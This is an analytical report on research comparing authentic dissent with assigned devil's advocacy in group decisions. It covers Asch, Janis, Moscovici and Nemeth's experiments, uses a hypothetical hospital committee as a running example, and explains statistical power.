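# Authentic dissent and assigned devil's advocacy: what the experiments show, and what they imply for internal critics at AI companies

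## The problem: early agreement and the appointed critic

Devil's advocacy is a common remedy for groups that agree too early. The group or its leader assigns someone to criticise the favoured option, whatever that person believes. For decades, psychologists and management researchers have compared this practice with the authentic dissent it imitates, in which the critic holds the dissenting view.

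Suppose a hospital's five-person purchasing committee must choose a new patient-records system. After twenty minutes, all five prefer the same vendor. The chair, uneasy that they agreed so quickly, asks the head of pharmacy to play devil's advocate, though she has no objection of her own. She suggests that moving the old records will cost more than the vendor's estimate, and that the vendor has never served a hospital this large. The other four answer both points, and all five vote for the vendor. The chair may now feel that the committee has tested its choice, but it is hard to tell from the minutes whether it has.

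### Why groups agree early

Part of the answer is conformity, which *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* defines as people adjusting their behaviour, opinions and attitudes to match the majority's, even when they hold a different view. In the best-known demonstration, from the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one unsuspecting person among six to eight confederates and asked everyone in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. He had told the confederates to give wrong answers in some trials. In those trials, his 123 real subjects answered wrongly 36.8% of the time, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023), which also reports that a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications found an average of 25%.

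Franzen and Mader also repeated the experiment with 210 people from the campus of the University of Bern, using five confederates per subject, and found an error rate of 33%. The rate fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers, so money reduced the group's influence but did not eliminate it. They then asked their subjects political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%.

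Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, points out that about 68% of the answers in Asch's critical trials were independent and that some subjects never gave way. He also notes that a subject may follow the group out of uncertainty about an odd task rather than fear of disapproval. Asch's result therefore supports only the claim that a unanimous group sometimes leads some people to say what they would not have said alone.

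Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who did the most to compare real dissent with role-played dissent, argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority draws its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger frees the others even when the challenger is wrong. An appointed critic also breaks the unanimity, but may not have the same effect, because Asch's subjects thought everyone in the room was an ordinary participant giving an honest answer, while the hospital committee has just heard its chair assign the critic's role.

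The other part of the usual answer is groupthink. In 1971 the Yale psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, asked how President Kennedy's advisers, an able group by any measure, could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-sponsored landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. He used the word for the way people think when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that it overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. He listed eight symptoms:

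- an illusion of invulnerability
- shared rationalisations that explain warnings away
- an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality
- crude stereotypes of opponents
- pressure on anyone who expresses doubt
- self-censorship
- an illusion of unanimity
- "mindguards", members who keep unwelcome information from the leader

In Janis's account, some people in the Bay of Pigs meetings disagreed with the plan. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, set out strong objections in a memorandum to the President and the Secretary of State, then kept nearly silent in the meetings, where he sensed an atmosphere of "assumed consensus". When Kennedy went round the table for the crucial vote, he did not call on Schlesinger. The President's brother took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him not to push the matter further. Senator William Fulbright, an outsider, spoke against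 the plan at Kennedy's invitation, but when he finished, the President moved to the next item without asking for reactions.

That history matters for the remedy because groups can agree early in two ways. Members may have doubts and keep them to themselves, as Schlesinger did, or they may absorb the group's norms so thoroughly that they hardly form doubts, which Janis thought more typical of groupthink. In the first case, an appointed critic might make it safer for members who already disagree to speak up. In the second, the critic has to invent the objections, like the head of pharmacy.

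The full theory of groupthink has done badly in tests. Janis based it on case studies that he chose because the decisions had failed. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions by having participants role-play a decision. According to Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, two predictions held, seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction, and the other 14 were not supported. Other researchers found that close-knit groups censored themselves less and dissented more, the opposite of what Janis expected. Nearly thirty years before *Groupthink*, Aldag and Fuller had already observed in *Beyond Fiasco* that articles warning of groupthink and proposing remedies kept appearing anyway.

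A narrower claim that predates Janis still holds. Groups can rely too much on agreement, and members who disagree can each assume they are alone and stay quiet. Aldag accepts this and thinks Janis's advice may still help groups that are new and under great stress. The case for an appointed critic needs only this narrower claim, so the failure of Janis's larger model does not defeat it.

### The remedy and its name

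Janis ended with nine recommendations, drawn largely from two successes, the Marshall Plan and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis. The sixth is that at least one member should play devil's advocate at every general meeting that weighs policy alternatives, challenging the majority's case as a good lawyer would. The first asks the leader to make every member a critical evaluator and to accept criticism of his own judgment. The ninth is a "second-chance" meeting, held after a preliminary consensus, at which all members voice any doubts they still have. The first and ninth try to draw out doubts that people really hold, while the sixth supplies criticism whether or not anyone has doubts. Janis conceded that open objections could lead to long debates in a crisis and to hurt feelings. His cases also can't show which of the nine measures helped, since successful groups tend to do several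 sensible things at once.

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. Pope Sixtus V established the office of Promoter of the Faith in 1587, and its holder soon became known as the *advocatus diaboli*. He was a canon lawyer who argued against making a candidate a saint by questioning the candidate's character, looking for holes in the evidence and contending that the reported miracles were fraudulent. Another official, "God's advocate", argued the other side. John Paul II cut back the role in 1983. The Church has sometimes sought out sincere critics as well. During Mother Teresa's beatification process, it heard from Christopher Hitchens, an atheist who fiercely opposed her.

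### Real dissent, assigned dissent and minority dissent

Hitchens and the canon lawyer differ in what they believe. The terms authentic dissent and devil's advocacy mark that difference, although the first describes a speaker's belief and the second describes a procedure, which some researchers call "contrived dissent." Minority dissent is disagreement by one or a few members of a group with the majority, whether or not it is sincere. Schlesinger was an authentic dissenter and a minority of one. A committee that splits three to two over two vendors, with both sides sincere, has plenty of authentic dissent, but its minority is only one person smaller than its majority.

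A critic's belief and the procedure that appoints him are separate, so either can exist without the other. George Ball, an Under Secretary of State to Kennedy and Johnson, is a clear example. He doubted the Vietnam policy long before anyone gave him a part to play. *Going to War in Vietnam* (American Diplomacy, 2007) recounts that in 1961 he warned Kennedy that within five years there would be three hundred thousand American soldiers there, and that Kennedy told him he was crazy. In July 1965 he sent Johnson a memorandum that began by stating flatly that the South Vietnamese were losing the war; ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' oral histories, quotes it.

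James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described what happened to those doubts in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Once Ball began to voice them, he wrote, colleagues "warmly institutionalized" him by encouraging him to be the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. As the war grew, they asked him from time to time to state his objections. Ball could feel that he had fought for the right side, his colleagues could feel that they had given the case against the war a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Thomson called this pattern the domestication of dissenters. He gave the White House aide Bill Moyers as another example, and Johnson reportedly greeted Moyers at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

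Thomson was one of the doubters, and he is guessing at Ball's feelings. He also allows that things might have gone wrong faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier. So the case cannot show that the role weakened Ball's arguments, which may simply have failed to persuade. It does show that a sincere critic can be labeled an assigned one, and that colleagues may then find him easier to live with.

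An assigned devil's advocate can also become an authentic dissenter. Suppose the hospital committee's chair gives the head of pharmacy a week to prepare. She calls two hospitals that use the system, learns that both lost records when they switched to it, and becomes convinced that the committee is about to make a mistake. The chair again introduces her as the devil's advocate, so her colleagues have no particular reason to notice that she now meets the definition of an authentic dissenter.

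Colleagues' beliefs about the critic are thus a further variable, which experimenters can set separately. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose known opinion matched the assigned position, one whose known opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. They reported that the real dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate whose known opinion matched the assigned position, which is roughly Ball's situation.

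### What the studies measure

"Better" needs a scale, and researchers have used at least six.

- Thoughts listed: after the discussion each participant writes down her thoughts about the case. Coders count them and sort them into internal thoughts, which come from the participant, and external ones, which paraphrase the case material or other people's comments. Nemeth describes the technique in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Coders can also ask which way the thoughts run. Divergent thinking considers several positions and produces ideas of one's own; cognitive bolstering produces further reasons for the view one already holds.
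- Ideas produced: researchers count the solutions that people propose and sometimes rate them too. Nemeth and colleagues did both in 2001.
- Information sought: researchers look at what people choose to read before deciding. A confirmatory search favours material that supports the preferred option over material that conflicts with it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey used this measure with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations.
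- Opinions changed: researchers compare views before and after. In an experiment with 58 people that Franzen and Mader review, 38% changed their opinion on a local political issue after a group discussion, against 8% of those who only read information that contradicted it.
- Decision quality: how good the decision is by an outside standard, such as a known correct answer or judges' ratings.
- Members' satisfaction: how content people say they are with the process, with the outcome, or with each other.

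The standard test with a known correct answer is the hidden profile, a group decision in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Suppose three people must choose between candidate A, who has six strong points, and candidate B, who has three. Every member knows all three of B's points but only two of A's, and no two members know the same points about A. Each member therefore prefers B, although together they know twice as many points in A's favor. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) reviews the replications and notes that groups repeatedly fail such tasks. Researchers have long suspected that dissent might help.

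A critic can improve a group's results on one measure but not on another. In the example, an assigned critic could find four faults in B, and the members would then list more thoughts and produce more arguments. They might still vote for B, because nobody had mentioned the points in A's favour. A high count of thoughts doesn't always mean the critic has helped, because if most of them are new reasons for the original choice, the critic has strengthened the members' commitment to it. Changed opinions are no more reliable as a measure, since a persuasive critic can talk a group out of a correct decision.

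Satisfaction can also change on its own. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, a laboratory study, groups that met through computers considered more alternatives and liked the process better than groups that met in person. Yet they needed more rounds of voting to agree, and were no more or less satisfied with the decision itself. Devil's advocacy can take more time, too. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates its favoured plan against a full counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. The devil's advocacy groups stated better assumptions and took longer to finish their plans. The study had only 25 groups, so the size of either difference is uncertain.

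A hospital that needs its staff to carry out a decision willingly may care about their satisfaction nearly as much as the decision's quality. When one overlooked flaw could cause a disaster, satisfaction matters little, and having many ideas doesn't help if the group still misses the flaw.

### Two questions

The rest of this report deals with two questions. The first is whether an assigned critic is better than none, and the second is whether an assigned critic is as good as a real dissenter. A study that compares groups with a devil's advocate to groups without one can answer only the first question. A study that compares a devil's advocate to an authentic dissenter can answer the second, but it can address the first only if it also includes groups with no dissent. Writers on management often cite evidence on one question as if it settled the other.

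The answers also matter to different people. The hospital's chair had nobody who disagreed, so she had to decide whether to appoint a critic or go straight to the vote. Kennedy had Schlesinger in the room, who already thought the plan was wrong, so his question was whether an assigned critic could take the place of a real dissenter. AI companies that now pay staff to attack the companies' own safety arguments may face the same question.

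## Theory: why sincerity might matter, and why it might not

The main reason to doubt that an assigned critic can replace a real dissenter comes from research on how minorities influence majorities. In that research, colleagues are thought to react to a critic partly by working out why she disagrees, so it matters whether she means it. Management researchers studied devil's advocacy in business planning, and their case for it rests on what the critic says, whoever she is. A practical argument, common in advice on running meetings, is that an assigned role protects the critic from her colleagues.

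### Why people listen to a persistent minority

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were confederates, and asked each person to name the colour. When the confederates called every slide green, the four real subjects said "green" 8.42% of the time, against 0.25% in a control group, according to *Minority Influence*, a handbook chapter by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016). When the confederates said green two-thirds of the time and blue the rest, the figure was 1.25%, statistically no different from the control group's. Even the consistent pair had only a small effect on what people said aloud, but in a later colour test taken alone, subjects who had heard that pair began calling blue-green shades "green" sooner than control subjects did.

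Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, explained why consistency should matter. A minority that never wavers seems to have a clear view, to be committed to it and to be unwilling to compromise. People at first assume that it is wrong and look for an easy reason to dismiss it, such as bad intentions or a physical handicap. If they find none and the minority keeps going, they start to check its judgment against the object itself, here the slide. Someone who disagrees with a majority instead wonders why she does not see what the others see, and pays more attention to them than to the slide.

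Their own experiment, with 46 students in Paris, offered some evidence that a minority could change what people saw as well as what they said, but they called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established". Other work suggests that a minority's influence does not come from repetition. In a 1974 variant that Butera and colleagues describe, confederates who said "green" to bright slides and "green-blue" to dim ones seemed more confident, and had more influence, than confederates who said "green" every time, apparently because people look for signs that a position has been thought through.

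### Nemeth's account

Charlan Nemeth kept the emphasis on consistency, but while Moscovici studied when a majority adopts a minority's view, she studied how well people think after hearing that view, whether or not they adopt it. *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990) restates the theory she published in 1986. It starts from the premises that people tend to assume majorities are right and minorities wrong, and that being opposed by a majority is more stressful than being opposed by a minority.

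Someone who finds most of the group against her thinks hard, but only about whether the majority's answer or her own is correct, and she often adopts the majority's. Someone who faces a lone, persistent dissenter is under less pressure to choose. She wonders how he can be so wrong and yet so sure, and goes back to the issue. She considers several positions, not only his, and may notice things that neither of them had mentioned. That is why Nemeth expects dissent to help even when the dissenter is wrong. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, add that it helps even when the group does not value the dissenter.

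A 1987 experiment shows the difference between the two kinds of thinking. Nemeth and Kwan showed people strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed. Everyone read the capitals forwards, as "NOW". Nemeth and Kwan then told some people that most of their group had read them backwards, as "WON", and told others that only a minority had. Everyone then looked for as many words as they could find in new strings. People who had faced a majority read backwards more often but found fewer words in other ways, so they did no better than people who had met no disagreement. People who had faced a minority read forwards, backwards and in mixed orders, and found more words.

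### The recall experiments

The 1990 experiments tested whether minority dissent also helps people take in plain information. In the first, 66 female undergraduates, in groups of four, heard three taped lists of 14 words. Each list had four fruits, placed at the beginning and end, and ten words from five other categories, such as birds and tools. Each woman wrote down the first category she noticed, which was nearly always fruits. The experimenters then falsely told some of the women that one member of their group had first noticed birds, and told others that all three other members had. Some heard this about one list and some about all three. Finally, all the women heard the 42 words again in a new order and wrote down as many as they could, then did the same with 30 new words.

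The second experiment, with 91 other women, used the same lists but varied how consistent the lone dissenter was. Some women read that she had noticed birds every time, others that she had switched to tools on the second list, and others that she had joined the majority on the second list. The experimenters told a fourth group that everybody had noticed fruits every time.

| Feedback | Original words recalled | New words recalled |
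|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| None | 48% | 54% |
| One dissenter, on one list | 54% | 62% |
| One dissenter, on all three lists | 60% | 63% |
| Three dissenters, on one list | 51% | 56% |
| Three dissenters, on all three lists | 39% | 51% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| None | 46% | 51% |
| Everyone agreed | 41% | 49% |
| One dissenter: birds, birds, birds | 50% | 58% |
| One dissenter: birds, tools, birds | 46% | 53% |
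| One dissenter: birds, fruits, birds | 43% | 47% |

In the first experiment, recall of the original words matched Nemeth's prediction. Compared with women who got no feedback, women recalled more words when a lone dissenter disagreed with them on all three lists and fewer when a majority did. Dissent on a single list made no reliable difference. The results for new words fit the prediction less well, since a dissenter on one list helped about as much as a dissenter on all three.

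In the second experiment, only the steady dissenter led to reliably better recall than no feedback, and the difference was barely significant. The test statistic was 1.7 with 35 degrees of freedom, which passes the usual 5% threshold only if the test counts differences in the predicted direction alone. Recall with the dissenter who switched to tools fell in between. With about 18 women in each condition, the experiment is fair evidence that a steady minority helps and weaker evidence that an unsteady one doesn't.

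The women who heard that everyone agreed recalled slightly fewer words than those who heard nothing, but the difference could have been due to chance. The first group is the closest match to the hospital's purchasing committee, whose members had the majority on their side.

The dissenter in these experiments was fictitious, gave no reasons and argued with no one. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of knowing that someone consistently sees things differently. None of them included a role-player, so applying the results to devil's advocacy requires further argument.

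### Why a role might spoil the effect

Sincerity might matter because it signals commitment. Nemeth and colleagues suggest that people take a wavering minority to have no settled position. An assigned critic can be steady and still give no sign of commitment, because her colleagues know that the chair asked her to object. They don't have to wonder why she disagrees, so they have no particular reason to reconsider the issue.

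Suppose the hospital committee thinks there is a 20% chance that the vendor is a bad choice. A colleague whom nobody asked to object would keep objecting in 60% of the cases where the vendor is bad and in 10% of the cases where it is good. Her persistence should raise the committee's estimate to 60% before anyone weighs her reasons. An assigned critic objects whether the vendor is good or bad, so only her reasons can move the estimate from 20%.

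Two older findings support this by analogy. In 1974 Nemeth and Wachtler had someone argue a minority position on compensation for an injury, and varied whether he chose his seat or had it assigned. When he chose the seat at the head of the table, the others saw him as more confident and he influenced them more, though only in their private judgments and on related cases. In some of the Swiss psychologist Gabriel Mugny's experiments, rigid minorities lost influence when people could attribute the rigidity to the members' psychological traits. These experiments suggest that the same position can have less influence when people can explain it without considering its merits, though none of them included a devil's advocate.

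The argument does not easily explain the results for a devil's advocate who is known to believe what she says. Her role explains why she is speaking but not why she holds the view, so her colleagues still have something to puzzle over. If the argument were right, she should do nearly as well as an unassigned dissenter, but in the 2001 experiments she did no better than the other devil's advocates.

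Nemeth offers further reasons in Spirituality & Health. Role-playing shows none of the courage of real dissent, listeners know the speaker is acting even when her words match her beliefs, and nobody can persuade an actor to change her position. These reasons are plausible, but Nemeth says she and her colleagues identified them "upon reflection", so the results that prompted them cannot also count as a test of them. If courage is what matters, the theory has to cover what a dissenter risks by speaking as well as why she disagrees.

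### The case that only the content matters

Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and Richard Cosier, who shaped the strategy literature's debate on structured conflict from the late 1960s onwards, started from a different problem. A manager who receives a single recommendation from an expert often cannot see the assumptions underneath it, and the planners may have stopped noticing them too. Mason and Mitroff thought the best way to expose those assumptions was dialectical inquiry, which sets a full counter-plan against the original. Mason thought a critic who only attacks can leave managers with nothing to put in the plan's place. Cosier defended the simpler method of devil's advocacy, which critiques the plan without offering another. Both procedures assign people to their sides, and neither depends on what those people believe.

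Suppose the vendor's estimate for moving the hospital's records assumes that they are all in one format. If the head of pharmacy asks whether they are, somebody can look in the database, and the answer will be the same whether she was worried or just working through a list of questions. On this account, criticism helps by directing the group's attention to something it can check. Stone and colleagues measured the kind of benefit this would produce when they compared the quality of their groups' assumptions.

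Contrarians can also help regardless of the quality of their reasons. INSEAD Knowledge describes an analysis of hypothetical contrarians, some of them always wrong, which found that listening to them could improve a team's long-run performance. Teams tend to hold on to options that look promising but fail to deliver. Contrarians help teams drop these options, and they don't need to be sincere to do so.

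Most real objections are harder to settle than a question about file formats. If the head of pharmacy says that the vendor will struggle with a hospital this large, her colleagues must decide how seriously to take her. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, claims that groups discount a challenge they think is insincere. The extract also points out that an arbitrarily chosen advocate has done her job even if she lets the others refute her, so she has little reason to press the point or look for a better one. A sincere critic may therefore raise better objections, and the strategy researchers could accept that as a reason to prefer her without giving up their view.

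Researchers who want to isolate the effect of sincerity give the real dissenter and the devil's advocate the same script. If the real dissenter then does better, her arguments cannot be the reason. But if the two do equally well, they might still differ in a meeting where each has to find her own arguments.

### The case for protecting the critic

Dissent can be unpleasant. The Optimist Daily reports that in Nemeth's mock juries, other jurors ridiculed the dissenter, and the student who played the part asked for "combat pay". Schlesinger faced gentler pressure over the Bay of Pigs. Clearer Moves' *Structured Dissent*, an unsigned guide, argues that assigning someone to disagree keeps the dissent from hurting her reputation, because everyone expects it of her. The guide offers no measurements, and its claim is probably too strong, since colleagues can resent a critic who does the job well.

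If listeners take a dissenter seriously partly because she is risking something, a role that protects her from that risk also removes a reason to listen. Whether the chair should assign the role then depends on whether anyone with doubts would speak up unasked. If the head of pharmacy already has an objection and is willing to make it, appointing her can only make it sound less serious. If she would otherwise keep quiet, an objection that is taken less seriously is better than none. The chair usually doesn't know which is true, since a member who is hiding her doubts looks much like one who has none.

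### What the role does to the critic

Preparing a case can also change the critic herself, and here an assigned critic may have an advantage. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, asked 50 students at Ohio State University whether college education should be general or specialised. He then told each student to expect to write essays for one side, which he chose arbitrarily. Before writing, the students judged whether ten arguments, five for each side, were valid. He scored their judgments from −10 (entirely in favour of general education) to +10 (entirely in favour of specialised education).

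Students who expected to defend their own side judged the arguments in its favour. Those who favoured specialised education averaged 4.08 and those who favoured general education averaged −3.87, a gap of about eight points. Among students who expected to argue against their own side, the averages were 1.70 and 0.00, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Greenwald also tested 48 students who expected to write nothing, and their gap was 5.44. Students were therefore normally somewhat biased, and expecting to argue the other side reduced that bias.

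The assignment also moved the students' final opinions a little towards the side they had been given, though none of them wrote the essays. An earlier run with 66 students had shown the same pattern more strongly, but Greenwald suspected its instructions had hinted at what he hoped to find, so he rewrote them.

The groups who expected to switch sides had only 13 and 10 students, so the results show less bias than usual but cannot establish that there was none. Greenwald also warned that the effect might hold only for unfamiliar arguments, since people who have already learned to reject an argument may go on rejecting it. A committee that has debated vendors for a year might therefore get little from the exercise. Nemeth has doubts about devil's advocates, but she says in Behavioral Scientist that writing a long memo against one's own decision can open up the writer's thinking much as real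 dissent does.

Only the critic gets this benefit, and her colleagues may change their minds no more than before. It also depends on her initially favouring the plan. If she already opposed it, Greenwald's evidence suggests that arguing against it would leave her as one-sided as anyone defending her own view.

### What each account predicts

More than one of these accounts could be true of the same meeting. Their predictions differ most clearly when an assigned critic and an unassigned dissenter make the same points in the same words.

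| Account | No critic | Assigned critic | Assigned critic known to be sincere | Unassigned dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth: people think more widely when they must work out why someone disagrees | Members stay with the view they share | Little new thinking, because the role explains the objections | Nearly as good as an unassigned dissenter, unless listeners also need to see courage; then no better than other assigned critics | The most divergent thinking, even if the dissenter is wrong |
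| Mason, Mitroff and Cosier: criticism exposes hidden assumptions | Assumptions stay hidden | Better decisions if the objections are good | The same, for the same objections | The same, for the same objections |
| Protection: a role lowers the cost of objecting | Members with doubts keep quiet | Someone objects, at little cost to herself | A member with real doubts speaks, at little cost to herself | Objections come out only if someone accepts the cost |
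| Greenwald: preparing the other side's case reduces the preparer's bias | No change | The critic judges both sides more evenly, if she began in favour of the plan | No gain for the critic, who is defending her own view | No gain for the dissenter, who is defending her own view |

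## Nemeth's two experiments on real and role-played dissent

The best way to tell these accounts apart is to compare a real dissenter with an assigned one who uses the same words. Charlan Nemeth ran two such experiments at Berkeley and published both in 2001. She recalls in Spirituality & Health that she had been voicing doubts about devil's advocacy for years before she began the work in 1998, when three graduate students took an interest. Much of the popular advice against appointing a critic goes back to these two experiments.

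### An injury claim and a scripted dissenter

In the first experiment in *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and colleagues (2001) had participants settle a personal injury claim. Groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. Each group had to agree on compensation for "pain and suffering", choosing among eight options that rose in steps of $75,000, from $1–$75,000 up to more than $525,000. Nemeth had tested the case beforehand and knew that people would pick a low figure. Every participant initially chose one of the two lowest options, below $150,000.

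Each participant then read what she took to be the votes and arguments of the other three. In fact the experimenters had written all of them in advance. On the first ballot she learned that two of the others agreed with her. The position of the last member, person B, depended on the condition:

- No dissent: B also favoured low compensation.
- Authentic dissent: B favoured high compensation, and the participant had every reason to think B meant it.
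- Devil's advocate: B favoured high compensation, but the participant knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

B's arguments were identical in the two dissent conditions. After the deliberation, each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and coders counted these thoughts and sorted them by source and direction.

The "authentic" dissenter was as fictitious as the devil's advocate. The strength of the design is that the conditions differed only in what participants believed about B. Nobody could see or hear her, so a half-hearted delivery could not explain a worse result for the advocate. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a critic, whatever the critic privately thinks. If its result is right, people who mistake a sincere colleague for an appointed critic should respond to her as they would to an appointed one. James Thomson thought roughly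 this had happened to George Ball over Vietnam.

Some participants may have suspected that B was not real. That would probably have narrowed the gap between the conditions, because participants who doubted the authentic dissenter would have reacted to her much as they would to a role-player. Suspicion therefore explains a missing difference better than it explains one the experimenters found.

### What the participants thought

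Nemeth wrote in 2018 that participants who faced authentic dissent had, in general, "the most internal thoughts". She gave no figures, so she may have meant either the number of a participant's own thoughts or their share of all the thoughts the participant listed.

One participant can list more thoughts of her own than another, yet those thoughts can make up a smaller share of her list. Someone who lists five thoughts, four of them her own, has a share of 80%, while someone who lists twelve, six of them her own, has a share of 50%. A higher share can therefore mean either that a participant thought more for herself or only that she repeated less of what she had read. Nemeth's comment that people who faced authentic dissent were "actually thinking!" fits the first reading, but a higher share alone would not confirm it.

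Nemeth considers the direction of the thoughts more important, and the best-known finding concerns direction. Participants who faced authentic dissent considered both sides of the case in a balanced way, which this literature calls divergent thinking. Those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position than the authentic-dissent group did, which is called cognitive bolstering. Nemeth interprets this to mean that devil's advocacy did the reverse of what its users want, because participants seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

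To show that the advocate made people more entrenched, the experiment has to show that their thoughts were more one-sided than those of people who faced no dissent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of thoughts favoured the participant's own side when nobody dissented, 70% when an advocate did, and 50% when the dissent was authentic. The advocate would have had no effect, even though people who faced her were more one-sided than people who faced a real dissenter. The experiment had a no-dissent condition, so Nemeth and colleagues could make the comparison, but Nemeth's 2018 account gives only the contrast between the two kinds of dissent. The abstract of the second experiment is more cautious than that account, saying that the advocate "appeared to foster" thinking aimed mainly at bolstering.

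Bolstering is not always a fault. When the head of pharmacy raised two objections to the hospital's preferred vendor, her colleagues answered both. If a psychologist had then asked them to list their thoughts, those answers would have been counted as support for the view they already held, even if they were correct. Thought-listing therefore cannot show whether a critic helped by prompting people to find good replies or made matters worse by prompting them to find bad ones.

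### Opinions and memory

Nemeth's 2018 account of the compensation case covers only the participants' thoughts, not whether the authentic dissenter moved anyone towards a higher figure. Her theory does not require that result, because she holds that dissent improves thinking whether or not it converts anyone. The account therefore offers no evidence that an authentic dissenter is more persuasive than a devil's advocate.

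She reports nothing on recall either, the outcome on which a lone, steady dissenter had helped in the 1990 experiments with word lists.

### Why the number of participants matters

Nemeth's 2018 account also leaves out how many people took part in the compensation experiment, and readers need that number to judge how far to trust the result. A worked example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that an experiment has 15 people in each condition, and that a comparison of two conditions gives a t value of 2.14. A t value is the gap between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that gap, so it mixes the size of an effect with the size of the sample. To recover the size, one converts it to a standardised difference, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of scores within a condition. For two conditions with n people each:

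d = t × √(2/n) = 2.14 × √(2/15) ≈ 0.78

Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant in one condition scores higher than nearly four-fifths of the participants in the other. But with so few people, the estimate is very imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 1.5, so the data are compatible with either a negligible effect or a very large one.

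The second thing to ask is whether such an experiment was likely to find a real difference at all. Statisticians call that chance the power of a study, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The figures here assume the usual two-sided test at the 5% level:

| True standardised difference | Chance that 15 people per condition will show it | People per condition needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
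| 0.4 | 18% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 26 |
| 1.06 | 80% | 15 |

With 15 people per condition, the true difference would have to be near 1.1 for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it. Even if the true difference equaled the estimate, the researchers would have had little better than an even chance of a significant result.

Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the true difference. With 15 people per condition, an observed difference has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference were 0.4, any significant result in the same direction would be nearly double that or more. The estimate of 0.78 is only just above the threshold, as we would expect if chance had inflated it.

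Replications in psychology give some idea of how much such estimates shrink. According to the psychology magazine Spiegeloog, the Open Science Collaboration reported in 2015 that it had reproduced the original effect for only 39 of the 100 papers it tried to replicate, and that the average effect was half its original size. Half of 0.78 is about 0.4, and an experiment with 15 people per condition would detect a difference that small less than one time in five.

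The number of outcomes also matters. In the compensation experiment, coders scored participants' thoughts on their number, their direction, and whether they were the participant's own. If there were no real effect and the three measures were independent, there would be a 14% chance that at least one would pass the 5% test. The true figure is lower because the measures come from the same lists of thoughts and so are not independent. Still, a result like the one in the example, with a probability of about 4% on its own, would leave little room to correct for testing three outcomes.

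A non-significant difference is just as hard to interpret when samples are small. If the t value in the example had been 1.54, the standardised difference would have been about 0.56, large enough to matter if it were real. The experiment would have been too small to show whether it was, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the two conditions had the same effect. The gap between a significant 0.78 and a non-significant 0.56 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

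The compensation experiment makes it somewhat more likely that people respond differently to a critic they think is sincere than to one they think is playing a part. Nemeth's account doesn't indicate how large the difference is, and if the conditions had as few participants as in the example, a larger study could plausibly find a difference half that size or smaller.

### A devil's advocate who means it

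Participants in the compensation experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. They may have assumed that she privately agreed with them. If so, the result shows that people discount a critic who is pretending, but it is little evidence of how they respond to an assigned critic who believes what she says. Nemeth and colleagues addressed this in the second experiment, which used three kinds of devil's advocate.

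Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again through computers. The dissenter was the experimenters' accomplice and typed her comments from a prepared script, which was the same in every condition. Participants' knowledge of her differed:

| Condition | Did the experimenter ask her to play devil's advocate? | What participants knew of her own view |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic dissent | No | She believed what she argued |
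| Advocate, view matches the role | Yes | She believed what she argued |
| Advocate, view contradicts the role | Yes | She agreed with the majority |
| Advocate, view unknown | Yes | Nothing |

In the first two conditions, the dissenter had held her view from the beginning, everyone knew it, and she made the same arguments for it. The only difference was that in one of them the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate. Nemeth writes that almost everyone expected the advocate's own view to matter, and most people would have predicted that an advocate who meant what she said would do as well as an authentic dissenter.

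After the eight rounds, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could, and coders scored their number and quality. According to Nemeth, people who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the advocates. Results did not differ among the three advocates on any measure, so it seems not to have mattered whether the advocate believed what she said, or whether anyone knew if she did.

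Neither the abstract nor Nemeth's 2018 description gives the number of participants, the average number of solutions or a test statistic, so the advantage could have been half a solution per person or five. The missing numbers matter even more for the finding of "no difference" among the three advocates, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. If each condition had only about 15 people, the study would have missed a medium-sized difference (0.5 standard deviations) between two kinds of advocate about three times in four. A sincere advocate might then be appreciably better than an insincere one even though the experiment found no difference.

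The comparison between the authentic dissenter and the sincere advocate does not have that weakness, because Nemeth and her coauthors report a difference between them. But that difference is the most surprising result in either experiment, so it most needs checking.

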